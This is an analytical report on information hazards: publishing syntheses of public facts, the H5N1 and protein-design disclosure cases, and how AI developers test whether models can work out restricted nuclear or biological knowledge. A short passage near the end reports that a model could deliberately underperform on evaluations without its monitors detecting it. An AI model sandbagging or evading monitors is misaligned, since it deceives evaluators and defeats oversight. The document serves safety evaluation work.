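The legal rules depend on who owned the information, its subject, or what someone could make with it. People who follow the information-hazard norm instead estimate how likely misuse is, how much damage it would do, and what everyone would lose if the information stayed secret. Suppose publishing a paper adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. That is ten expected deaths, so the paper may be worth publishing if it helps produce a vaccine that would save more than ten lives. But nobody can estimate that probability precisely, so careful scientists who agree on every fact in the paper can still disagree about whether to publish it.

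Whether information should be withheld can change without any official decision. For example, once people replace a weak cipher, publishing its flaw becomes mostly harmless. Restricted Data, by contrast, stays secret until the government releases it.

A norm of withholding hazardous information binds only the people who accept it. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to this moratorium until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In 2003, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. Neither agreement had legal force, so a scientist could have ignored the moratorium or taken a rejected paper to another journal. RAND, a research organisation,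 noted in a 2025 working paper that many institutions still have no systematic way to decide whether to disclose a hazardous finding.

Bostrom wrote that the benefits of information are often so large that the best response to a hazard is to do nothing. He also quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's warning that people with access to secrets gain status from them, which gives them a motive to oppose publication. He thought the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness might itself be an information hazard, because each convenient exception could weaken the habit of reporting truthfully.

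### If every part is already public

People who want to publish a synthesis often argue that it can do no harm because its parts are public. Bruce Alberts said something close to this when he defended the paper on the milk supply. In full, the argument is:

1. Each part of the information is already public.
2. Anyone who would misuse the whole can find the parts.
3. Anyone who finds the parts can put them together correctly.
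4. Publishing the whole therefore gives nobody anything new and adds no harm.

Public sources that together reveal restricted knowledge may be hard to find, because nobody has labelled them as related. Someone who needs the right three papers out of 1,000 on a subject faces about 166 million possible combinations. An expert would rule out most of these at a glance, but a published synthesis shows non-experts the right one. This is probably why the Department of Energy withheld the Livermore physicists' list of public sources.

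Putting the parts together correctly is a separate problem, because public sources contradict one another and some are wrong. If a design depends on five quantities and the literature gives two values for each, there are 32 possible versions. Anyone who publishes the correct version saves readers the work of finding the errors themselves.

Confirmation can help even a reader who already has the right answer, since a group that is unsure of its design may not want to spend money building it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie points out in *Knowing Machines* that the government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* backfired in this way, because it in effect officially confirmed some of Howard Morland's guesses. A model's answer usually inspires less confidence, unless the developer or an official vouches for it.

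Publication also shows people where to look. Bostrom argued that discussing an idea that is already public can do further damage, because an attacker must otherwise search a vast number of possible ways to do harm for the most effective ones. Attempts to censor information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

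The argument therefore works only when the parts are easy to find and the reader can check how they fit together, which is true of adding 420 metres to 380 but not of designing a bomb. It is uncomfortable that AI models are making the argument stronger. If an attacker can have a downloaded model search the literature and combine the results, a published synthesis saves them little work. They may still learn from it that the answer is right and the subject is worth pursuing, but most of the uplift then comes from the model.

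### Whether assembled information is dangerous in itself

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that information is not the main thing a would-be builder of nuclear weapons lacks. They drew on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. Some people who favour secrecy claim that a complete and correct account of a weapon is dangerous whatever else its readers have, which would be true if information were the main thing a builder lacked.

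Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and copy, while tacit knowledge is practical skill, such as riding a bicycle. Nobody teaches a child to ride by handing over a list of instructions. If tacit knowledge is essential to making a bomb, a reader with perfect plans still has to learn much of the work by trial and error.

MacKenzie and Spinardi summarised their historical evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to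 copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original.

The Soviet example is weaker than it first appears, because producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war required a massive effort of its own. A better example is the Livermore laboratory, which opened in 1952. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. But these failures may not reflect a lack of skill, since the designers were deliberately trying unfamiliar materials and techniques.

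MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim that a lack of skill makes it impossible to build a bomb. Later builders have a better idea of how hard the task is, and they can borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional arms industries. A group that took short cuts might also build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Dennis concludes that a programme without the right skills will probably fail more often, cost more and take longer, but won't necessarily stop.

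Skills can also become less important as manufacturers build them into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that once depended on a technician with "golden hands" but now runs on a machine that any laboratory can buy. An editorial in Nature (2014) describes research by James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, who think that practical knowledge in biology is becoming explicit as scientists share it through new communications technology. Evidence about skill from nuclear history may therefore be a poor guide to biology.

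Materials are a further obstacle, and MacKenzie and Spinardi, like the National Security Archive, considered them the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. They are less of a barrier in biology, because organisms reproduce and companies sell DNA to order. Someone attacking a cipher needs only a computer, although it may have to be a very large one. The claim that assembled information is dangerous in itself is therefore weakest for nuclear weapons and strongest for ciphers, with biology in between.

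### The unilateralist's curse

When withholding is the right choice, one dissenter can still undo it. Suppose that ten labs discover the same hazardous fact, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each lab judges independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten keep quiet is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 65%, although each lab was 90% likely to make the right decision.

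Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of *N* parties independently has a probability *p* of wrongly acting, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The most optimistic party therefore decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish or careless. One of their examples is *The Progressive*, whose staff published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which several governments had each chosen to keep secret.

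The 65% figure depends on the labs making their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same evidence and advisers, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the figure will fall towards 10%.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which each party becomes less willing to act on its own judgement when others could act too. For example, the parties could vote. If at least six of the ten labs had to favour publication, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000, again assuming independent mistakes. A lab that can't confer with the others could publish only if it thought most of them would agree. It could also demand stronger evidence of benefit as the number of labs in the same position grows.

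These remedies are harder to use when a lab has worked out a secret from public sources. The lab doesn't know how many others have done the same, and it can't ask around without hinting at what it has found. Its own success is a reason to think others could succeed too.

Critics think the principle would suppress too much. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that independent action has usually been beneficial, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that Ellsberg might have won if outsiders had voted too. Letting outsiders vote is a poor solution for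 an information hazard, though, because someone would have to tell them the secret.

### The bird-flu papers

Two research teams tested the norm in 2011, when they altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn. It recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out details that would help someone repeat the work.

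NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why the board changed its mind. In February 2012 the researchers presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised their papers. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the WHO advised publishing both in full. At the end of March the board read the new versions, questioned the researchers, and heard from health officials, journal editors and security experts, partly in a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications.

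The majority did not think Fouchier's altered viruses were both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, while the minority thought they appeared to be both. The majority also expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, but the minority doubted that anyone could use them that way soon. The majority worried, too, that other countries would cooperate less if the United States censored useful information.

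All the members agreed that there needed to be a way to give sensitive details only to people with a legitimate use for them. No such system existed for the flu papers, which made a redacted version much less attractive. In April the US government accepted the board's advice, as Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*.

Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government. The American debate had surprised Dutch officials, who saw export licensing as their only tool, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, for which he could have faced up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine. He then applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. The minister responsible said he had weighed the freedom to publish against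 health and safety and had considered the American decision, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*.

Erasmus went to court over the principle. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in mid-2015. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the appeal judges saw no case to decide, since Fouchier had applied for and received a licence. As in the *Stagg* case in the United States, the judges left the main question open.

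*Science* published Fouchier's paper in June 2012, about six months after the board had advised removing the details. The procedure delayed the research without keeping its methods secret, and anyone with bad intentions could learn from the publicity which papers to read. The procedure did lead to some lasting changes. For instance, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to flag risky papers in its own journals, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

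### The Paraphrase Project

Thirteen years later, *Science* published a paper with the kind of restricted access that the flu board had wanted. The work began in late 2023, when Microsoft researchers preparing a case study for a workshop found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that DNA companies' screening software might miss. The companies use this software to avoid supplying someone with the genetic code for a toxin, and it is one of the few barriers between a design and a product. The researchers did the study on computers, so they could only predict which altered proteins would still be harmful.

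Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the team borrowed its approach from cybersecurity, where researchers often keep a flaw confidential until someone has fixed it. The team worked in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and published only after companies had widely adopted the repairs. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the repaired software detected the altered proteins much better.

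The researchers also asked government agencies and biosecurity experts how much to publish. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The researchers chose tiered access, which works as follows:

1. They sorted the data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive software.
2. A nonprofit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) controls access to them.
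3. Anyone who wants access must give their identity, employer and intended use.
4. An expert committee reviews the request.
5. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

IBBIS can release material when the risk has passed, and a trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed such a system.

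The arrangement delayed disclosure by nearly two years and required an endowment, which Microsoft gave IBBIS to keep the system running. Scientists also need a committee's permission to check the sensitive parts. The delay gave DNA companies time to repair their software before the public heard about the weakness. The flu researchers had no such option, because no company could issue a patch against a virus. Microsoft has an interest in presenting the project as a success. Its account omits how many requests the committee has approved or refused, so it is hard to judge how well the system serves outside scientists.

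Others now want to restrict more than single papers. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes sorting the tools themselves into tiers by risk. Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, would limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data that could help someone misuse AI. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed such a framework, partly because nobody can withdraw data once it is on the open web.

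### Whether secrecy slows the defenders

Withholding information also keeps it from people who could use it for protection. A committee of the US National Research Council gave this reason when it advised against restricting access to the genomes of dangerous microbes. Its chairman, Stanley Falkow, said in Russo's *NRC wants genome data unfettered* that there was "much more to be gained" from the free exchange of information. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the same objection to Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal, which might have restricted much of the early research on the virus just when laboratories around the world needed it.

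Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to keep the restrictions narrow and review them regularly, which would reduce the problem if officials moved quickly enough. In 2020, the first human trial of a COVID-19 vaccine began about two months after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome. A ten-month confidential process like Microsoft's would have been far too slow.

The harm secrecy does to defenders depends largely on whether anyone can identify them in advance. Microsoft could tell a small number of DNA companies about the flaw because those companies were the ones that could fix it. In a pandemic, useful work may come from a laboratory that nobody would have thought to inform. Ciphers are a mixed case because a lab can quietly warn the few people who maintain the main encryption software, but millions of organisations then have to install the replacement, and most of them will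 want to know why.

Tiered access also works only if outsiders cannot work out what is in the restricted files. A capable model might reconstruct the missing details from the published part of a paper and other public sources, without IBBIS approving a request. Withholding would then only delay access, and its value would depend on how defenders used the delay. DNA companies used Microsoft's ten months to repair their software, whereas the delay to the flu papers produced no comparable defence against the virus.

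## Testing whether a model can work out restricted knowledge

A lab usually can't tell whether its model's answer about a secret is right. If a model produced a detailed design for a weapon component, the lab's physicists could check the arithmetic and catch some mistakes, as DeVolpi and colleagues did with Howard Morland's article. But they could not tell how closely the design matched a real one, and the officials who could tell are not allowed to confirm it.

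The more questions a model answers correctly, the more the law may limit what the lab can do with the results. Zhang and Henderson think an answer to a nuclear question may be Restricted Data even if the model assembled it from public sources, and an accurate answer about a missile part may be technical data that the lab can't show to its foreign staff.

### Why the answers are hard to mark

Unlike biologists, cryptographers can try out an attack on a cipher, so they mostly avoid this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a test of whether the model can design DNA that screening software would miss. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model.) A program scores the designs, but Anthropic has little trust in the scores because the program may reject designs that would work and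 pass designs that wouldn't. To score the designs properly, someone would have to make the DNA. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

Human markers disagree about how much a model helps. Anthropic asked experts to rate its model's help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer. Two of the chemistry experts found the help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0. Reviewers also found that some of the model's doses and yields were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others tended to build on them.

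### What developers publish about nuclear tests

Evaluators without a security clearance cannot fully grade a model's answers about nuclear weapons. OpenAI acknowledged this in its *o1 system card* (2024), which covers an early reasoning system. The company said it used no classified information or Restricted Data in its tests, so it could not assess certain steps in developing a weapon, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy's help.

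OpenAI could use only unclassified material to test o1. Nine experts held 42 conversations with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The final ratings were low risk for 32 conversations and medium risk for 10. Four were first rated high, but other experts lowered those ratings. The model also took two multiple-choice tests, of 222 and 87 questions, written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The released version scored 70% on the shorter, harder test.

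These tests could show that o1 knew a good deal of public nuclear engineering, but they were poorly suited to detecting whether it had worked out a secret. Some of the nine experts had worked in government, and if one of them had recognised a classified fact in an answer, they could not have told OpenAI.

Anthropic's September 2026 card lists chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear ones, although Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had one section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens by summarizing the seven most important points about the model's safety, none of which concerns nuclear weapons.

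This doesn't mean that developers have stopped testing models on nuclear knowledge, since Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still working on such testing with the government. Developers also have a reason not to publish results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that publications on this subject may create information and attention hazards, and it releases them only after experts have reviewed them. But a reader of a card without nuclear results can't tell whether the model did well, did badly or was never tested.

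### Harmless stand-ins

Researchers can avoid using secrets by testing a model on a harmless problem that resembles the restricted one. They choose a recent discovery, check that the model hasn't seen it, and ask the model to work it out. Because the problem is harmless, everyone involved can see the right answer.

Suppose researchers have just found a better way to train AI systems, and testers ask a model to invent a method that works as well. The testers can measure how much of the researchers' gain the model's method achieves. If the researchers' method raises a score from 50 to 60 and the model's method raises it from 50 to 55, the model has achieved half the gain.

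Measurements like these would also show whether a model had overstated its results. Someone who asked a model for a secret weapon design might have only the model's own account of how well the design would work.

A stand-in based on a published discovery is useful only until the next models train on that discovery, which may happen within months. If a newer model then did better, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from better reasoning rather than memory.

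Unpublished work stays usable as a test for longer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents tackled the main question of a paper that nobody outside the research team had read. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged both results and rejected them. This is a close but harmless equivalent to testing a model on a state secret, because the judges knew an answer that the model could not have looked up. However, authors may undervalue approaches unlike their own, and two papers are a very small sample.

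Anthropic used a crop-protection task as a proxy to test whether Mythos 5.1 could replace scarce expertise. Five biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a fictional engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams from the general ones, and the best general team beat a specialist team on every measure. Nobody tested the plans on real plants.

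The choice of stand-in problem can decide the result. An Anthropic model disproved the 3SUM hypothesis in the same year that other agents failed with the two unpublished papers, so a lab that wanted a reassuring or an alarming answer could probably find a problem to produce it. A fair stand-in would match the restricted problem in how scattered the evidence is, how many steps the solution takes and whether the model can check its work along the way. Only someone who knows the secret can match the two well, and a stand-in that matched too closely would give clues about how to work out the secret.

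### Proxy benchmarks

A proxy benchmark covers a dangerous subject but leaves out the dangerous content. The best-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to write. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of something hazardous.

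They screened the questions as follows:

1. Experts in each subject flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it.
2. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, since most of the concerns were about those subjects.
3. The team assessed the publication against the EAR and the ITAR, with advice from outside lawyers.

The screening removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept private and used to check the public ones. Two open-weight models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after the researchers applied an unlearning method. The public questions were therefore a reasonable guide to those two models' knowledge of material too sensitive to publish.

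Benchmark scores are a much poorer guide to rederivation. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon. The benchmark has to leave out this ability, which matters most for aggregation and derivation, because the answer key to a question that tested it would contain the restricted result.

Li and colleagues trusted low scores more than high ones, and took a low score to mean that a model probably lacked the knowledge to help with misuse. That was reasonable for a chatbot in early 2024, but an agent can now search for facts it lacks. High scores have also become harder to interpret. Newer models may have trained on the questions, which have been public since 2024, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can guess many of the biology answers from their length.

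### Cleared evaluators

A cleared evaluator is a tester with a security clearance who can compare a model's answers with the actual secrets. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons. NNSA staff tested whether Claude 3 Sonnet would share dangerous nuclear information, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

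This arrangement solves most of the verification problem because the testers know the right answers and a secure facility can hold any answer that turns out to be classified. But cleared testers can give a model hints without meaning to. The Livermore laboratory reduced this risk by keeping all contact with its three physicists in writing. A tester who asks again after a wrong answer and stops after a right one also reveals which answers are right. Testers can reduce this problem by fixing their questions in advance.

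The main drawback of classified testing is that the public learns almost nothing. Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found. When news of such testing gets out, accounts can conflict. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the NSA. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports a milder account from an unnamed official, who said that the model had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

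The US government has since expanded this kind of testing. A voluntary review system that President Trump set up in June 2026 lets it examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The NSA has a key role in the programme, although its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. In September the White House asked for American reviewers to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute did, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. If British testers get less time with a model as a result, the public will depend more on the US government, which has its own reasons for keeping results secret.

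### The nuclear classifier

The NNSA's testing did lead to one public product. On August 21, 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the two organisations built it without sharing what they had to protect:

1. After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could legally share with Anthropic.
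2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, from examples that the NNSA supplied.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.
5. Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the process.

The test set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic used artificial prompts because real ones would have exposed its users' conversations to the government.

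The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since every error was a missed prompt, the misses were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a set of 300, that would be about 220 concerning prompts, about 11 of them missed, and about 80 harmless ones.

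Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations, it would have about a 1 in 11 chance of flagging none of the 80. Small error rates also matter more in real use, where nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose that 100 out of every 100,000 nuclear conversations are concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the concerning ones but also flag 999 harmless ones, so more than 90% of its warnings would be false.

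Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system that reviews several flagged conversations together classified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's testers, who were sending dangerous requests as part of their job and didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier works well on real conversations but has published no error rates for them.

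The classifier sorts conversations by topic and does not check whether Claude's answers are correct, so its accuracy is not evidence of whether Claude can rederive a nuclear secret.

### Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the whole effort is security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier protects nothing.

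Anthropic's main argument for the classifier is that, as models become more capable, developers need to keep watching whether the models can provide dangerous technical knowledge. The Nth Country Experiment supports this argument, because three physicists produced a credible bomb design without access to any secrets. Khlaaf's argument is strong when a model would have to recall a restricted fact, but a model doesn't need to have seen the fact to derive it or piece it together from other information.

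She has a better case against anyone who treats the classifier as evidence of danger. A company can build a filter for answers its model can't give, and neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published anything showing that Claude could have helped a weapon designer. The classifier is best seen as a cheap precaution, worth having if there is a modest chance that a later model could give such help and if false alarms don't block too many students and engineers.

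### How export rules obstruct biological tests

Many of the best people to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons are foreign, so the tests can involve deemed exports. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of a tester in Washington who sends controlled results to a British colleague in California. The exclusions for public information are unlikely to apply, because labs keep their test results confidential.

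A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes labs to finish their tests within weeks. A lab can delay its release, use only American testers or risk breaking the law.

The problem is smaller under the EAR than under the ITAR. The EAR require no licence for many transfers of biological technology to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which work together to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Transfers to a Canadian or British tester would therefore often need no licence. The ITAR require approval for transfers to almost any foreign person, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude information about biological agents.

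Both agencies can issue authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. A lab that regularly uses the same foreign specialists could apply well before its next release. But an application has to specify the technical data, and a lab can't know exactly what a new model will produce until someone has tested it.

The EAR also forbid Americans anywhere in the world to provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. A researcher who gets a model to describe part of that process might worry about breaking this rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think a genuine safety test does not break it, but they want the government to confirm this.

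Their article names no test that a lab cancelled or delayed. The best evidence that the obstacle is real comes from OpenAI, which told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for a general authorization to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This is more credible than a typical company complaint about regulation because OpenAI was asking for permission to do safety work that takes time and money.

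Bloomfield and colleagues propose two remedies:

- **Guidance:** The agencies would explain which licences suit these tests, promise to decide on applications by a deadline, and confirm that genuine safety tests don't break the rule on helping weapons programmes.
- **Safe harbours:** Approved organisations could test models with foreign specialists without a licence for each transfer. In return, they might have to use people from low-risk countries, screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept audits.

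The paper acknowledges that export rules also give labs a reason to test, since a lab could be liable if its released model gave controlled information to foreigners. A safe harbour that covered only testing would keep that incentive. It would help less with nuclear tests, because a foreign specialist would still need access to classified information to mark the answers.

### Separating recall, aggregation and derivation

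Testers can't tell from any of these designs alone how a model reached its answer. They also have to control what the model has seen and can look up, then compare its answers under different conditions. The bridge example, in which the secret is the total length, illustrates this.

| What the model gets | What a correct answer suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Recall | The model combined or derived facts from its training without writing down the steps |
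| One part-length | Recall of the total or the other part | A lucky guess |
| Both part-lengths | Aggregation | The model already knew the total |
| The train's speed and crossing time | Derivation | The model already knew the total or both part-lengths |
| A web search that records every page | The route that the record shows | Some of the answer came from training |

Testers need to compare results across rows. If the model fails with the question alone and with only one part, but succeeds with both parts, aggregation is the best explanation. If it succeeds in every row, the test shows only that it probably already knew the answer.

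Testers can rule out recall completely by inventing the connecting fact, as researchers did with planted facts such as the hidden cities. But this measures a general ability. To learn whether a model could work out a particular real secret, testers need to know whether the answer was in its training data.

Testers can ask the model about a discovery made after its training data end. Mythos 5.1's data end in June 2026, so it should not recall a discovery from that September unless people had already discussed it in a talk or a draft. The developer can also search the training data for the answer. The most reliable method is to train a new model without the relevant documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did. However, their models were far smaller than a frontier model, and repeating the work at full scale would be extremely expensive.

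Web searches need their own controls. Anthropic's card lists the sources the company blocked when testing Mythos 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very difficult questions. A blocklist only covers pages that someone thought to include. Testers could instead give the model a fixed copy of the web from before the discovery.

Both kinds of control are harder to use with a real secret. A list of the pages that reveal the secret would be a guide to finding it, so the list would have to be secret too. The developer has the training data, but the cleared evaluator can't tell the developer what to search for. The developer could solve this by letting cleared staff search the data, preferably on government computers so that the search terms stay secret.

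### What a failed attempt leaves open

A model may fail a test because the testers gave it too little time. The session that produced the 3SUM proof ran to 16 million tokens, and the model might have failed a test that stopped after one million. A model may also fail because its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic ran several of its biological tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without that training, and even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

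A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade monitoring, so this isn't evidence that Astra does it on its own. Still, a low score from Astra is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than a low score from a model that couldn't fake one.

Outsiders can seldom check a developer's negative result. Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, expand existing tests that involve people and commission independent assessments. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research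 institute Simula, reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the previous model's best benchmark results, partly because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing systems.

Even a well-designed test can miss an ability that appears only occasionally. If a model fails 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would get six correct answers on average, and almost certainly at least one. A codebreaker could find the correct answers by trying all 100 on a real message, but someone designing a bomb would have no safe way to tell the few correct designs from the roughly 94 wrong ones.

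## Reporting a finding without spreading it

Suppose a physicist without a security clearance is testing an unreleased model at a lab in California. The model gives her an answer about a nuclear warhead and the missile that carries it. The answer is more detailed than anything she can find in public, and she suspects that some of it is secret. Rules written for other purposes cover parts of what she should do next, but no public rule covers all of it.

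### The first hours

She should stop asking the model about the subject. No rule requires this, but each further question could produce more restricted information, and repeating the question would show which details the model gives consistently. The drawback is that one answer may be a fluke, but cleared evaluators can repeat the test later. The lab also needs to pause any automated tests that might ask the model the same question hundreds of times overnight. If a released model might give the same answer, the lab should block the subject in that model too.

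The next task is to limit who can see the answer, and a rule covers this step. Part 1045, the Energy Department's classification regulations, applies to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data. That person must protect the information at the highest classification level it might have until someone with authority reviews it. The Code of Federal Regulations treats such material as a working paper, so they must date it, mark every page with the possible level and category, and write "Draft" or "Working Paper" on the cover.

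Those instructions work for a paper report locked in a safe, but a model's answer may already be in a shared log, a backup and a dashboard that fifty colleagues can open. Few AI labs have approved storage for nuclear secrets, but the lab can move the copies it finds to a machine with no network connection and list everyone who has seen them. The list also matters for export law, because if a foreign colleague opened the dashboard, that may count as a "deemed export". Nobody should paste the answer into another model to ask whether it looks secret, because that creates another copy.

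Deleting everything would stop the spread, but nobody could then work out whether the model had recalled the answer or derived it. That requires the exact question, the model version, the settings and any pages the model opened. Export rules generally require companies to keep records of their exports for five years, but Part 1045 makes long storage awkward. A working paper kept for more than 180 days needs review by a derivative classifier, someone trained to apply the Energy Department's secret classification guides, and a private lab is unlikely to employ one.

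A lab could seal the answer itself in one file and keep a separate record for managers and auditors that contains only dates, names, model versions and actions taken. That record could also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed file, a short code calculated from its contents, to prove later that nobody had altered it. The lab should add random data to the file before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, if the file contained only "800 metres", anyone with the fingerprint could find the answer by calculating the fingerprint of every plausible length and looking for a match.

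### The confirmation problem

The physicist still doesn't know whether the answer is secret, and asking could make things worse. If an official says yes, the lab learns that the text contains a real secret and, in effect, that the model got it right. This is the confirmation problem. If officials answer every harmless question, a refusal also means yes. Even a few replies can do damage, because five yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out the right version of a design from 32 possibilities.

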